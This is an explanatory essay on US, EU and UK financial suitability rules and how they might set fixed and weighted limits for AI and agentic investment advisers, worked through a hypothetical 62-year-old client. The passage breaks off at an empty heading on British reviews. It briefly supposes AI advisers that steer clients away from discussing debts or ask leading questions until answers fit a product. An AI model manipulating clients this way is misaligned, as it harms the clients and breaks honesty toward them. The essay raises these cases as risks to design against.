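# Financial suitability rules as a guide to setting client-specific limits for AI advisers

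## Suitability, client profiles and AI advisers

Suitability is the legal requirement that a financial recommendation fit the circumstances, aims and attitude to risk of the client who receives it. A share that makes sense for a 35-year-old surgeon with a steady income may be far too risky for a retired person who lives on her savings, so regulators judge a recommendation in light of the client. American regulators have done this since the late 1930s, and have had to decide what an adviser must find out about a client, what records to require and what to do when the advice doesn't fit. People who build AI advisers, systems that use a language model to recommend financial choices to a person, now have to make much the same decisions. Some of a client's circumstances should probably stop such a system outright, while others should only influence its advice, and it is not obvious which are which.

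The Joint Forum's *Customer suitability in the retail sale of financial products and services* (2008), a survey of 11 countries by banking, securities and insurance supervisors, defines suitability as the degree to which a product matches the client's finances, objectives, risk tolerance, needs, knowledge and experience. A suitability duty requires the firm to judge for itself whether the product fits, whereas a disclosure duty requires it only to give the client the facts and leaves the decision to her. In most countries the suitability duty arises only when the firm makes a recommendation, which is a communication the regulator treats as advice to act. A client who picks a product unprompted may get some disclosure or a warning. The vast majority of the countries also bar firms from contracting out of the duty, though a client with enough wealth or expertise may fall outside the retail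 protections.

### Who owes the duty

In the United States, the standard of conduct depends on the kind of firm. A broker-dealer buys and sells securities, for customers or on its own account. An investment adviser charges for the advice itself, and under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 it is a fiduciary, which means it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. Neither the Act nor the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, specifically defines that duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) says it consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. The fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship, not only individual recommendations. Brokers became subject to a comparable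 standard much later, after a longer process.

Banks owe the duty too when they sell investments. The Joint Forum explains that American banking groups make most of their retail securities sales through affiliates that must register as broker-dealers, so the securities rules apply to those sales. In December 2008 Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, told banks to take extreme care when offering investments as an alternative to time deposits, for example to a customer about to renew one. Banks had to base any such proposal on a proper assessment of suitability.

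### How the duty arose

American brokers at first had to follow two separate rules. The New York Stock Exchange's rule, which survives as a retired text in FINRA's *Rule 405. Diligence as to Accounts*, required member firms to learn "the essential facts relative to every customer". Brokers called it the "know your customer" rule. Mundheim (1965), in *Professional Responsibilities of Broker-Dealers*, observed that the exchange seemed to value the rule mainly as protection for members against customers who would not pay.

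The other rule came from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered in 1939 under the Maloney Act, a 1938 statute that let the securities industry police itself through registered associations. *Liability of Broker-Dealers for Unsuitable Recommendations to Institutional Investors* (Poser, 2001) dates the rule to 1939. A member who recommended a security had to have "reasonable grounds for believing that the recommendation is suitable for such customer", based on the facts, "if any", that the customer had disclosed. The rule left open whether the member had a duty to ask for those facts.

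Mundheim's case for such a rule starts from the premise that nobody can make a sensible investment decision without knowing whose goals and needs it serves. A thousand shares of some company may suit one investor, while another should hold no more than a hundred and a third should hold none. Brokers advertised themselves as professionals, on a par with doctors and lawyers, and customers trusted them accordingly. Mundheim argues that a firm that invites such trust should bear some of the responsibility when an investment turns out to be wrong for the customer. He compares this duty to the warranty that a seller implicitly gives when a buyer relies on the seller to choose goods for a known purpose.

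Better disclosure would not have served the same purpose. *Broker-Dealer Obligations to Customers* (Fishman, 1966) recounts a 1956 case in which the SEC upheld the suspension of a firm that urged a highly speculative security on customers it knew had limited means. Mundheim describes a more extreme case, in which no list of risk factors would have helped the customer. A firm in a precarious financial state recommended an investment in itself to a 79-year-old who, as the firm knew, was retired, living alone and senile.

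For decades the NASD rule had little force. Fishman counts only 35 proceedings under it through 1961 and concludes that it had failed as an ethical standard. A broker who broke it risked discipline from the NASD but no legal sanction. In 1978, however, a federal appeals court held that an unsuitable recommendation violated the SEC's main antifraud rule, and Poser describes a broader, gradual shift of the doctrine from ethics to law.

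The NASD became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007. FINRA (2011) announced successors to both old rules, one for knowing the customer and one for suitability. They took effect in July 2012 with a longer list of facts that a broker must try to gather. The SEC (2019) adopted Regulation Best Interest in June 2019, and brokers had to comply by 30 June 2020. A broker who makes a recommendation to a retail customer must now act in that customer's best interest and cannot put its own interest first. The older test of fit still applies as part of this duty, because the broker must consider a product's risks, rewards and costs in light of the customer's profile. British rules are still changing. In *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026), the FCA, the UK conduct regulator, consulted from March to May on making simpler forms of advice easier for firms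 to give.

### One client's profile

An adviser needs a client profile to check advice against. The profile records the client's circumstances and preferences, such as age, savings, time horizon, cash needs and attitude to risk. In its guidance on the 2012 rule, FINRA explains time horizon as how long the customer plans to invest to reach a particular goal. It explains liquidity needs, its term for cash needs, as the extent to which the customer wants or needs to be able to turn investments into cash quickly without a significant loss.

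Attitude to risk is harder because the phrase covers two different things. Risk tolerance is how much risk the client is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much she can lose and still meet her essential needs. Her tolerance depends largely on her temperament, and her capacity depends on her savings and bills. FINRA's guidance puts both under "risk tolerance", which it defines as the customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. This combined definition is awkward when a client is willing to risk more than she can bear to lose, or less.

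British regulators were more careful here. *Assessing suitability* (2011), draft guidance from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, separates the risk a customer is willing to take from the risk she is able to take. It calls her ability to absorb a fall in value "capacity for loss". The final version changed little of the wording, according to Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability*. The FSA found that most advisers considered a customer's attitude to risk but that many failed to take proper account of capacity for loss.

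For example, a hypothetical 62-year-old client has $200,000 and needs $150,000 of it in three years, for spending that she cannot give up or put off. She has no other money to fall back on, but she says she is happy to take high risk.

She can afford to lose $50,000. Suppose stocks might halve before she needs the money, and the rest of her savings holds its value. If she keeps a share *s* of her $200,000 in stocks, she would lose half of that amount in the bad case, or $100,000 × *s*. To keep the loss within $50,000, *s* can be at most 0.5, so her capacity allows at most 50% in stocks.

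| Share in stocks | Left if stocks halve | Short of $150,000 by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $175,000 | nothing |
| 50% | $150,000 | nothing |
| 75% | $125,000 | $25,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The 50% ceiling does not depend on her appetite for risk, so it would stay the same if she were even bolder. A suitable share can be lower than the ceiling, because the advice has to fit her risk tolerance as well as her capacity. If she were timid, a suitable share might be 20%, or zero.

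The ceiling depends on the facts and assumptions behind it. In general it equals (savings − need) ÷ (savings × worst fall). An adviser who plans for a 40% fall gets 62.5%, and one who plans for a 60% fall gets about 42%. The ceiling also changes with the value of the account. Suppose she starts with half her money in stocks and they drop by 30% in the first year. She now has $170,000, and if stocks might still halve from there, she can keep only about 24% in them. A program that stored "50%" as her limit and bought more stocks to get back to half could leave her $22,500 short. The adviser has to protect the $150,000 and work out the percentage from it.

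### Limits and weights

A builder can put her capacity into an automated adviser as a fixed limit or as part of a weighted objective. No expected benefit can outweigh a fixed limit, which engineers call a hard constraint. For this client, it might rule out any portfolio that would leave her with less than $150,000 if stocks halved, and the system would then look for the best of the remaining portfolios. A weighted objective scores several factors and lets a gain on one make up for a loss on another, so each factor is a soft constraint.

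A crude weighted objective would average her tolerance score of 10 out of 10 and her capacity score of 5 to get 7.5, and recommend 75% in stocks. In the bad case she is $25,000 short, because the average lets her high tolerance offset her limited capacity for loss. Giving capacity four-fifths of the weight lowers the score to 6, the recommendation to 60% in stocks and the shortfall to $10,000, but the recommendation will exceed the ceiling as long as her tolerance has any weight in this formula. Real questionnaires can have similar faults. The FSA was concerned that firms' scoring often gave answers inappropriate weight and conflated different answers.

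Fixed limits are still not the right choice everywhere. A portfolio with 51% in stocks is barely riskier than one with 50%, yet a 50% limit forbids it. A limit based on a wrong number, such as a need of $150,000 that is really $100,000, also blocks good advice. And many entries in a profile have no point beyond which a portfolio becomes intolerable. A client's investment experience or tax position, for example, may only make one portfolio somewhat better than another.

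### Robo-advisers, AI advisers and agentic advisers

Such a limit is easier to build into some kinds of automated adviser than others. A robo-adviser uses set rules to turn answers to a fixed questionnaire into a portfolio, so the same answers yield the same portfolio. Anyone who can read the rules can check whether "happy to take high risk" would ever push this client past 50%.

An AI adviser can work from open conversation and take in details that no questionnaire covers. The client might mention the $150,000 in passing, or correct herself about the date. But no written table connects her facts to the advice. A developer who wants her capacity to set a firm limit on the advice has to build that limit in some other way, perhaps through instructions, training or a separate check on each recommendation, and then test whether it holds. Using software does not take a firm outside the suitability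 rule. FINRA wrote in 2011 that whether a person or a computer program initiated a communication makes no difference to whether it is a recommendation.

An agentic adviser is an AI adviser that can also carry out transactions without approval for each one. A client can ignore a bad recommendation in a chat window, but an agentic adviser may buy bad stocks before the client hears about them.

That also complicates overrides, in which a client instructs the adviser to go ahead with something it has judged unsuitable. Mundheim would have let a broker sell a customer a security the broker thought too risky for her, once the broker had explained the risks in a way that let her judge them for herself. FINRA's 2011 notice, citing earlier cases, makes clear that a customer's acquiescence does not make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. With a human broker, the two positions are compatible because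 advising and taking an order are separate acts. The broker can recommend against putting everything in stocks and then place the order the client insists on. An agentic adviser does both jobs, possibly on a standing instruction the client gave months earlier, so its builder has to decide whether a limit governs what the system recommends, what it buys, or both.

In a profile like hers, the $150,000 looks like the strongest candidate for a fixed limit on an AI adviser, and her taste for risk looks like something the adviser should weigh within that limit. It is less clear which other parts of the profile should be fixed limits and which should be weighed. Even the $150,000 can only bind the adviser if it has asked about the figure and recorded it correctly.

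## How the rules define suitable advice

Suitability rules specify what an adviser must learn about a client and may then recommend. Some also specify when the adviser must recommend nothing. A programmer could turn some passages almost directly into code, but others leave nearly everything to the adviser's judgment. American and European law differ on what an adviser should do with a client who is willing to take more risk than she can afford.

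### Rule 2111 and the client profile

FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, the American suitability rule for brokers, lists nine parts of a customer's investment profile. Other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status and investment objectives come from the older NASD rule. In 2012 FINRA added age, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. The broker must also consider anything else the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation.

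Rule 2111 treats the factors as generally relevant but gives them no weights. It says the importance of each may vary with the facts of the case, so the broker has to judge how much each one matters for a particular client. Tax status matters a great deal to someone choosing between taxable and tax-exempt bonds, but hardly at all to a charity that pays no tax. A formula that gives risk capacity four-fifths of the weight for every client therefore can't be faithful to the rule. For the 62-year-old who needs $150,000 of her $200,000 in three years, capacity should arguably be the only factor that sets the most she can hold in stocks. For a 30-year-old with a secure job and $5,000 in a side account, it may barely matter.

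A broker may skip a factor only with a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", to believe the factor is irrelevant. FINRA explained in 2011 that it requires this record because the listed factors are generally relevant and often crucial. A firm can record the reason once for a whole category of customers. In its questions and answers on the rule, FINRA suggests that a firm might treat age as irrelevant for customers that are companies, or liquidity needs as irrelevant if it will recommend only liquid securities.

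In the liquidity example, a firm that recommends only stock funds might sensibly stop asking about the 62-year-old's cash needs because she could sell the funds within a day. But she would still come up short if she had to sell after stocks halved, so the firm would have to learn about the $150,000 through its questions on time horizon or financial needs. Even so, a builder would do well to copy the default of treating an empty field in the profile as an error unless somebody has explained why it is empty.

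According to FINRA, it is ordinarily enough for a broker to ask the customer for information. The broker can generally rely on the answers unless the questions were confusing, the customer shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or other red flags suggest the information is wrong. If a customer declines to answer, the broker cannot assume the missing information, but may still make a recommendation if the remaining facts give a reasonable basis for it. A language model could easily guess a plausible income from a customer's job and home town, but the guidance appears to forbid that kind of assumption.

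Some customers choose objectives that seem to conflict, such as safety and maximum growth. The firm then has to find out what the customer wants and decide how to handle the difference. One way is to keep separate profiles for separate accounts, which FINRA allows if the firm has evidence that the customer intended it. The 62-year-old could put $150,000 in a safe account for her planned spending and $50,000 in another where she takes as much risk as she likes. If the risky account lost everything, she would still have her $150,000. But the firm could not use the risky account's profile to justify buying stocks in the safe one.

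### The three obligations

Rule 2111 has three main obligations, called reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative suitability. Reasonable-basis suitability requires the broker to understand a product's potential risks and rewards, and to reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. More complex products require more diligence. A broker who recommends a product without understanding it breaks the rule even if the product suits many people, and FINRA adds that approval by the firm's product committee does not change this. A list of approved products would therefore be only a start for an AI adviser. It is unclear what would count as a language model understanding a product, but the firm's staff would presumably need to understand whatever the model recommends.

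Customer-specific suitability requires the broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits this customer, given the customer's profile. A separate, stricter provision forbids any recommendation, including one for continuing purchases, unless the broker reasonably believes the customer has the financial ability to meet the commitment. This provision is probably the closest that Rule 2111 comes to a fixed limit, since nothing in it lets a high expected return make up for a lack of means. But it may be narrower than risk capacity. The 62-year-old can pay for $200,000 of stocks today, and "commitment" most naturally means the price and any later payments, such as those on a loan used to buy more stock. It is less clear that the word covers spending she has planned for three years from now.

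Quantitative suitability requires that a series of recommendations, taken together, not be excessive for the customer, even if each may be suitable in isolation. An AI adviser that checked trades only one at a time could approve a hundred without detecting that their combined costs were depleting the account. The duty used to apply only to brokers who controlled the account, formally or in practice. FINRA cited a case that found control in practice where a customer routinely followed the broker's advice because she could not evaluate it. The current text has no control condition, so the duty applies even if the customer approved each trade.

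### Measures of excessive trading

In a hypothetical account with an average value of $100,000, the customer buys $600,000 of securities over a year on the broker's recommendation and pays $20,000 in costs.

The turnover rate is purchases divided by average account value, so $600,000 ÷ $100,000 = 6. The broker has bought enough to replace the whole account six times. The cost-to-equity ratio is costs divided by average account value, or $20,000 ÷ $100,000 = 20%. The investments have to gain 20% in the year, before costs, for the customer to break even. Cost-to-equity equals turnover multiplied by the cost per dollar of purchases, or 6 × 3.33% ≈ 20%.

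American disciplinary decisions commonly treat a turnover rate of 6, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20%, as a sign of excessive trading. Rule 2111 names both measures but sets neither level. It also names in-and-out trading, the quick sale of securities a customer has just bought. Under the rule, these factors "may provide a basis" for finding a violation, but no single test defines excessive activity. There are good reasons to keep them as indicators rather than turn them into limits.

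One reason is that the measures can flag an account in which nobody has traded excessively. If a new customer brings $100,000 in cash and invests all of it in the first month, her turnover for the month is 1, or 12 at an annual rate. The measures can also conflict. If trading costs were 0.1% of purchases, a turnover of 6 would cost only 0.6% of the account. The result also depends on which trades count. FINRA cites a 2009 decision that trades the broker did not recommend cannot be counted toward either figure. If the customer had ordered $240,000 of the $600,000 in purchases herself, turnover would fall to 3.6.

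A more serious problem is that a level low enough for most customers may be far too high for some. For the 62-year-old with $200,000, a cost-to-equity ratio of 20% means $40,000 in costs, out of the $50,000 she can afford to lose. Even a ratio of 10% would leave her with $180,000, and if stocks might still halve, the most she could hold in them would drop from 50% to about 33%. A broker who treated 20% as a permitted maximum could stay below it all year and still ruin her plans. In software, these measures make more sense as alarms that prompt an account review, with a lower threshold for clients who can afford to lose little.

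### What Regulation Best Interest adds

Rule 2111 no longer applies to the 62-year-old's personal savings. Since June 2020, FINRA has excluded from the rule any recommendation that falls under Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule for brokers who advise retail customers. A retail customer is a natural person, or that person's legal representative, who uses the recommendation primarily for personal, family or household purposes. The definition has no wealth limit. Rule 2111 still covers companies, charities and other customers who don't meet this definition. If the client ran a bakery and asked a broker where to invest the company's spare cash, the broker would have to satisfy Rule 2111.

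Rule 2111 has a partial exemption for large institutions, including banks, insurers and others with at least $50 million in assets. It applies only if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate investment risks independently and the institution affirms that it is exercising its own judgment. FINRA notes that the exemption removes only the customer-specific obligation, so the broker must still understand the product and avoid excessive trading.

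The care obligation in Regulation Best Interest has the same three parts and the same list of profile factors as Rule 2111, but it sets a higher standard. Recommendations are now judged by the customer's best interest, and the broker must understand a product's costs as well as its risks and rewards.

Older case law had already partly restricted brokers from putting their own interests first. In 2012 FINRA described cases in which brokers had done this. One advised customers to buy promissory notes that financed the broker's business. Another urged customers to borrow so that they would buy more shares and generate more commission. But FINRA also said that cost was only one of many important factors and that a broker did not have to recommend the least expensive product.

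The idea of comparing alternatives comes from the SEC's 2019 release accompanying the regulation. A broker should generally consider the reasonably available alternatives that the firm offers. The broker does not have to search the whole market, identify a single best product, or recommend the cheapest one.

A product can satisfy Rule 2111 on its own merits, while Regulation Best Interest also calls for comparing it with alternatives. Suppose a firm offers two funds that track the same stock index, one charging 0.05% a year and the other 1%. On $100,000, the more expensive fund costs about $2,850 more over three years, before any growth. Either might pass a simple suitability test, but under Regulation Best Interest the broker would struggle to justify the more expensive one unless it offered the customer something more. An AI adviser built for this standard would need to compare products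 as well as screen them.

Neither American rule normally obliges a broker to keep watching the account. Both FINRA's test and Regulation Best Interest apply when the broker makes the recommendation, and FINRA explains that even explicit advice to hold a security does not usually create a continuing duty. If a market fall reduced the share of stocks the 62-year-old could safely hold, a broker who had not agreed to monitor the account could ordinarily say nothing. A builder who wants the client's limit to stay suitable for three years has to recalculate it as the account changes.

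### The European duty to recommend nothing

MiFID II, a 2014 directive and the main EU investment law, separates a client's willingness to take risk from her ability to bear losses. *Article 25 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness and reporting to clients*, as published by ESMA, the EU's securities supervisor, requires firms to obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience; her financial situation, including her ability to bear losses; and her objectives, including her risk tolerance. The firm's recommendations must then fit both her risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses.

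The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) gives more detail. Under its Article 54, a transaction must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance. She must also be financially able to bear the risks and have the experience and knowledge to understand them. Nothing in the article lets a good result on one criterion make up for failure on another. A portfolio with 75% in stocks might match the 62-year-old's stated risk appetite, but a firm that plans for stocks to halve would have to reject it because she cannot bear the loss.

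In optimisation terms, these criteria define a set of permitted transactions, and a weighted objective can then be used to choose among them. The American text doesn't clearly require that order. A broker who gave a client's enthusiasm more weight than her need to pay her bills would probably still lose a disciplinary case, since under FINRA's precedents advice must suit her financial situation and needs even if she agreed to it. But that result would depend on a judgment about her whole profile, whereas European law states the separate condition explicitly.

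Article 54 also forbids a firm to make a recommendation in two cases: when it has not obtained the information that Article 25 requires, and when none of its services or products is suitable for the client. Suppose a firm sells only stock funds and the 62-year-old wants to invest her whole $200,000 with it. A program that ranks products by score would put one of the funds at the top even if all of them were unsuitable for her. In that case, the European rule would forbid the firm to recommend any of them.

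The requirement to refuse when information is missing is a little less strict than it sounds, because what counts as necessary depends on the nature and extent of the service. A firm may need fewer facts for narrow advice than for managing someone's life savings, but it does need to know whether the client can bear losses. If a customer will not discuss her finances, an American broker might still have enough information to recommend a very safe short-term product, while a European firm would have much less scope to make a recommendation.

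Article 55 of the European Commission's regulation lets a firm rely on what the client provides unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. The firm must also not discourage the client from providing the required facts. A chatbot that steered people away from talking about debts because such conversations led to fewer sales would probably break that rule.

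Other European provisions require firms to weigh alternatives. A firm must consider whether an equivalent product could meet the client's profile, taking cost and complexity into account. Before recommending that a client switch investments, it must analyse whether the benefits exceed the costs. Under a 2021 amendment, if no product meets a client's sustainability preferences, she may adapt them, and the firm keeps a record of her decision. The regulation has no similar procedure for adapting her ability to bear losses. That seems right, because that ability depends on her finances rather than her preferences.

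These tests also cover portfolio management, in which the firm trades for the client without asking her each time. If nothing is suitable, the firm must neither recommend a trade nor make one. This is a useful model for an agentic adviser, because a limit on what the system recommends would do little good if the system could buy the same thing unprompted. Automation does not reduce the firm's responsibility under Article 54. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* shows that British law kept this provision after Brexit.

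### The stalled EU reform

The EU came close to changing these rules in 2026. The Commission proposed the Retail Investment Strategy in 2023 as a directive on investor protection and a regulation on the short information documents that accompany many products. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2025. The European Parliament's *Deal on new measures to boost citizens’ investments in financial markets* lists the client's ability to bear full or partial losses among the suitability factors.

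Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes other changes. Advisers would have had to consider a client's need for diversification where possible, and to recommend the most cost-efficient product unless they could show that a more expensive one offered objectively greater benefits to that client. For simple, well-diversified and cost-efficient products, they could have skipped the full assessment of the client's knowledge, experience and existing portfolio. Linklaters calls this "suitability lite" and does not mention dropping the assessment of the client's finances. The negotiators were apparently more willing to relax checks on a client's understanding than on her finances.

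The briefing came out in June and treated the rules as final, but Parliament still had to vote. In November, Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, objected that consumers would be overloaded with information and that the deal did not ban commissions. The conservative Markus Ferber objected to new layers of regulation. *Plenary round-up* (2026), from Parliament's research service (EPRS), records that members adopted the regulation on information documents and that the directive is now with the Council, which represents the member states.

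An attempt to revive it is under way. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a sharply critical newsletter from a public-affairs firm, describes a slimmer proposal, "RIS Essentials", that would drop the test of whether commissions benefit clients, along with several checks on value for money. As of early December 2026 the directive has not become law, so the existing suitability tests in Article 25 still apply.

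### Targeted support in the UK

In Britain, the FCA's *PS25/22* created rules for targeted support, a service in which a firm makes a suggestion designed for a group of consumers instead of assessing each person in full. The FCA's board confirmed the rules as final in February 2026. Full individual advice remains a separate service with its own suitability test.

A&O Shearman's *Cheat sheet—FCA’s new targeted support regime summary* (2025) describes how targeted support works. A firm identifies a situation in which people might need help, such as holding a lot of cash. It then defines groups of consumers in that situation, which the rules call segments, and develops a ready-made suggestion for each one. The firm checks that an individual belongs to a segment before giving her the suggestion.

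The firm therefore judges suitability mostly in advance and for the group. But CMS's *Targeted support* explains that a firm must not proceed if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable for the individual, for instance because of something she has volunteered.

Suppose a firm defines a segment of people aged 55 to 65 with large cash savings and no debts. It suggests that they keep $20,000 in cash and move the rest into a fund with 60% in stocks. That might be reasonable for most of the group. But if the 62-year-old followed the suggestion, she would have $108,000 in stocks. If the stocks lost half their value and everything else held steady, she would be left with $146,000, which is $4,000 less than she needs.

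Better segments would reduce such errors. TLT's *FCA's guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design* reports that the regulator's examples cover which assumptions are reasonable and which characteristics should exclude someone from a segment. Planning to spend most of the money within five years would be an obvious reason for exclusion here. The guidance also reflects a trade-off, because each added question makes the suggestion fit better but brings the service closer to the full assessment it is supposed to avoid.

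Open conversation makes that tension worse. A short form may never reveal that the client needs $150,000 in three years, but she might well mention it to a chatbot. At that point the firm knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may be wrong for her. An AI adviser that delivers targeted support would need to recognise such a remark and stop, even if she still meets every formal criterion for the segment.

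### The provisions sorted by form

The table sorts the main provisions by how they constrain the adviser. A refusal forbids a recommendation under stated conditions, so it is the closest to a fixed limit. The rows for Rule 2111 show what the rule would require if it still covered the 62-year-old's personal savings.

| Form | Provision | Effect for the 62-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factors to weigh | Rule 2111 and Regulation Best Interest: profile factors | Her age, taxes, experience and taste for risk all influence the choice, with no set weights |
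| Factors to weigh | Regulation Best Interest: costs and available alternatives | The broker needs a reason to prefer the dearer of two similar funds |
| Indicator | Rule 2111: turnover, cost-to-equity and in-and-out trading | Costs of 20% would take $40,000 of the $50,000 she can lose |
| Refusal | Rule 2111: financial ability to meet a commitment | Rules out payments she cannot afford, but may not protect her later spending |
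| Refusal | MiFID II: ability to bear the risks | Rules out 75% in stocks if the firm plans for them to halve |
| Refusal | MiFID II: missing information | No recommendation if she will not discuss her finances |
| Refusal | MiFID II: no suitable product | No recommendation if the firm has only stock funds for her whole $200,000 |
| Refusal | Targeted support: known unsuitability | The firm stops if her need for $150,000 makes the suggestion doubtful |
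| Required procedure | Rule 2111: seek each factor or document its irrelevance | The firm asks about her time horizon and cash needs, or writes down why it need not |
| Required procedure | MiFID II: compare costs and benefits of a switch | The firm analyses the gain before moving her from one fund to another |
| Required procedure | Targeted support: check membership of a segment | The firm confirms that she fits the group before making the suggestion |

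The firm learns about the $150,000 through the required procedures. It then applies the refusals to rule out anything that would put that money at risk, and uses the factors to help choose among the remaining options. If the firm trades often on her behalf, the indicators may reveal a danger that isn't visible in any single trade.

The refusals are the obvious candidates for fixed limits in an AI adviser. Most concern either facts the firm lacks or commitments and losses the client cannot afford. None depends on the client's age alone or on her tax status. These texts give little support to a rule such as "no stocks for anyone over 60", though it would be easy to program, because they could allow stocks for a 62-year-old who has a large pension and doesn't need the money.

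These suitability provisions also leave each firm to decide how large a market fall its advisers should plan for, although regulators set numerical caps in a few other settings. Two firms could apply the same European test to the 62-year-old in good faith, yet a recommendation of 50% in stocks would pass at the firm that plans for a 40% fall and fail at the one that plans for a 60% fall.

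## How advice is documented, and what file reviews found

Two firms that plan for different market falls can both defend their advice to the 62-year-old, but only if each recorded the fall it planned for. Supervisors usually judge advice months or years later from the profile, recommendation and reasons in the client's file, and seldom watch an adviser at work, so the rules on what a firm must record limit what anyone can check.

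### What firms must write down

American brokers have considerable discretion over what they document. FINRA explained in May 2012 that Rule 2111 explicitly requires a written record only when a firm decides not to ask for part of the client profile. Otherwise, firms can match their documentation to the risk, with riskier or more complex recommendations needing more. Shares in a large, established company usually need no written analysis, while a complex product usually does. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019, it likewise encouraged brokers to document recommendations according to their risk but did not require a written basis for every one.

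This decision is also supposed to take the customer's profile into account, which a programmer could easily overlook. If a program prompted advisers for a written explanation only when a product was complex, an adviser could put all $200,000 of the 62-year-old's savings into large-company shares without recording any reasons, even though she could end up $50,000 short.

Firms may also need to document advice to do nothing. FINRA suggests that they consider documenting advice to hold a position that has become too concentrated, or a leveraged fund that resets daily and can drift far from its index over time. A broker may judge a recommendation by how well the customer's whole portfolio, including accounts at other firms, fits the customer's profile. But the customer has to agree to that approach, the firm should keep evidence of the agreement, and the broker has to know what the other accounts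 hold.

FINRA also notes that a broker who trades for a customer without telling her has implicitly recommended the trade. By the same reasoning, a purchase that an agentic adviser makes without telling the client would probably count as a recommendation, and the firm would need to be able to justify it.

European firms have less choice. They must normally give a retail client a suitability report before a transaction, stating in writing what they advised and how it meets the client's preferences, objectives and other characteristics. ESMA's *MiFID II Supervisory briefing* (2018), a non-binding set of questions for national supervisors, lists the investment term and the client's knowledge, experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss among the required contents. Firms must also send a report when they advise a client to hold or sell.

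For the 62-year-old, the part of the report on capacity could be very short. She needs $150,000 in three years, and the recommended 40% in stocks would leave her with $160,000 if stocks halved. A supervisor can check those figures, but would have little to check if the report recorded only that the portfolio matched her "balanced" profile.

Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, a firm's records should later show why it gave its advice, even if the client ignored it. They should include how the firm interpreted the client's answers and any change to the client's risk profile. The 2018 briefing prompts supervisors to ask whether new answers overwrite old ones, and whether a robo-adviser's records identify which version of the tool served each client. With those version records, a firm that finds a defect in one version can trace the clients who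 may hold unsuitable investments.

Version records will probably matter more for AI advisers. A developer can change the model, its instructions or a separate check on its output, and any of these changes might alter the advice. A firm that stores only the conversation may be unable to tell which clients received advice from a faulty version.

### Keeping the profile consistent

ESMA doesn't want firms to rely too much on clients' descriptions of themselves. A firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk, and should ask about her income and debts rather than whether she has enough money to invest. It should also compare her answers and contact her about any important contradiction, such as little investment experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk.

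The 62-year-old's answers might well prompt such a call, since she is happy to take high risk with money she can't afford to lose. Both answers may be true, so the firm should confirm that she needs the $150,000 and then keep both in the profile. If a program resolved the conflict by recording a medium attitude to risk, the profile would no longer show that she can't afford to lose the money.

Sometimes a profile changes because somebody wants to sell a product. ESMA suggests that firms look for profiles that change too often, or just before a recommended investment, and report them to the firm's control staff. Suppose the 62-year-old's recorded need is $150,000 on Monday and $100,000 on Wednesday, and she buys an all-stock fund on Thursday. The purchase passes the firm's test because she could still meet the lower need if stocks halved. A reviewer would have to read the profile's history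 to suspect anything. An AI adviser could cause the same problem without a salesperson by asking leading questions until her answers fit a product.

The guidelines come close to ruling out weighted averages in two places. Firms should not let a product's good scores on other risks offset its liquidity risk, because liquidity has to match how long the client is prepared to hold the investment. A fund that locks up money for five years does not suit a client who needs the cash in three, even if its volatility is low.

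ESMA takes a similar view of people who invest together. If a couple's circumstances differ significantly, the firm should work from the weaker finances, the lesser knowledge or the more conservative aims, or decline to advise them. ESMA thinks averaging the clients' knowledge would probably breach the duty to act in their best interests.

### Testing the algorithm

A firm that uses software to match clients with products has to test it, even if a human adviser presents the results. ESMA expects a document that sets out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, including its decision rules where relevant. The firm should also keep written test plans, test cases and results, and control and record every change. If the firm finds an error likely to make advice unsuitable, it may have to suspend the service. Staff who help define the tool must understand the reasoning behind it and its risks.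 ESMA also considers a tool unfit for purpose if it sorts clients or products into broad classes.

A language model has no decision rules to set out in such a document, so its developer would have to rely more on the tests. One useful test would keep the 62-year-old's finances fixed and vary only her stated taste for risk, across hundreds of differently worded conversations. The recommended share in stocks could vary but should never exceed 50% if the firm plans for stocks to halve. Another test would have her mention the $150,000 in her twentieth message instead of her first. The developer would need to repeat both tests after every change to the system.

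The guidelines don't specify how many test failures a firm may tolerate, which makes them hard to apply to a system that can answer the same question differently on different days. One breach in 10,000 conversations might look excellent in a test report, but the client in that conversation could still lose money she needs.

### How a supervisor rates a file

In a typical file review, the supervisor rates the advice in a sample of files as suitable, unsuitable or unclear. "Unclear" generally means the file lacks the information needed to decide. The supervisor can then trace the fault to the client profile, the firm's understanding of the product or the match between the two. Any of these faults could leave the 62-year-old with 75% in stocks.

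| Source of the fault | What the reviewer finds | Likely rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profile | The firm never asked when she would need the money | Unclear |
| Product | The firm recorded her need, but chose a "cautious" fund without noticing that it held 75% in stocks | Unsuitable |
| Match | The firm understood both her need and the fund, but gave more weight to her taste for risk | Unsuitable |

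A fixed limit on losses would have prevented only the bad match, because it can't protect money that nobody asked about or catch a misclassified fund. A builder who reads that most failed files contain too much risk should find out why before assuming a stricter limit would help.

### The British reviews

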